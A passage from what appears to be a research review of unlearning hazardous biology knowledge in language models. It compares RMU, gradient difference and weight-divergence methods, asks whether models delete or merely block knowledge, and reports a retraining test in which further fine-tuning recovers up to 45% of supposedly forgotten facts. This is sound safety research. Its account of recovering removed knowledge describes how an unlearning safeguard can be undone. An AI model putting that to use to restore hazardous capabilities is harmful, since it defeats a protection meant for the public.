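With RMU and a weighted version of gradient difference, the damage in the most separated models was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model. The third method, weight divergence regularisation, trains only on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. With this method, the damage in the most separated models was only about 1.3 times smaller than in the ordinary model, and the models' error ranges overlapped. The RMU model whose phase covered 20% of training was also an exception to the pattern,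 because it did as well as the most separated ones.

The design rules out differences in the unlearning data, which could confound a comparison such as the one between SUITE and the plain dataset. However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides the separation. They also left articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment out of both the forget and retain sets. Unlearning harmed the models more on these subjects than on distant ones, as expected when no retain examples mark the boundary. The more separated models again did better with two of the methods, but the RMU results were less clear.

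The experiment doesn't show whether the separated models lost their knowledge of biology or blocked it. Separation should reduce the side effects of both, because deletion would damage fewer shared features and blocking would trigger on fewer inputs unrelated to biology. The benefit was large for the two methods that train on forget examples and small for the one that doesn't. This is weak evidence for blocking, since training on forget examples can teach a model to recognise them. But the methods differ in many other ways, and a retraining test on the six models would give more direct evidence.

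### More precise blocking without removal

A better retain set makes training penalize false alarms more, and forget questions in more forms make it penalize misses more, but neither change rewards removing the knowledge. For example, Dang and colleagues' noise-trained models had fewer false alarms but relearned the hazardous knowledge faster.

Peleg and colleagues' own retraining test is consistent with this. They took models that had unlearned SUITE's topics and trained them further on the retain questions, which contain none of the forgotten facts. The table shows the share of facts recoverable after this retraining. Beforehand, JensUn++ had left at most 10% of the facts recoverable on any of the three models.

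| Method | Llama, 3 billion weights | Ministral, 3 billion weights | Qwen, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 18 | 45 | 20 |
| JensUn++ | 11 | 23 | 12 |

The models could not have learned the facts from the retain questions, so at least some of the knowledge was still in the weights. A few of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses, because a fact counts as recoverable if the model answers any one of many rewordings of the question correctly. Most facts were not recovered, which could mean that unlearning had removed them or that this retraining did not disable the gate.

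Layered Unlearning showed that the choice of retain data can still affect what retraining brings back. Researchers could test this with SUITE by keeping its forget questions fixed and training one model with the plain retain set and another with a graded one. They would stop both at the same level of forgetting, then retrain them on the same unrelated text. If the graded set only makes the blocking more precise, the second model should wrongly block fewer questions before retraining, and retraining should restore the forgotten facts just as easily in both.
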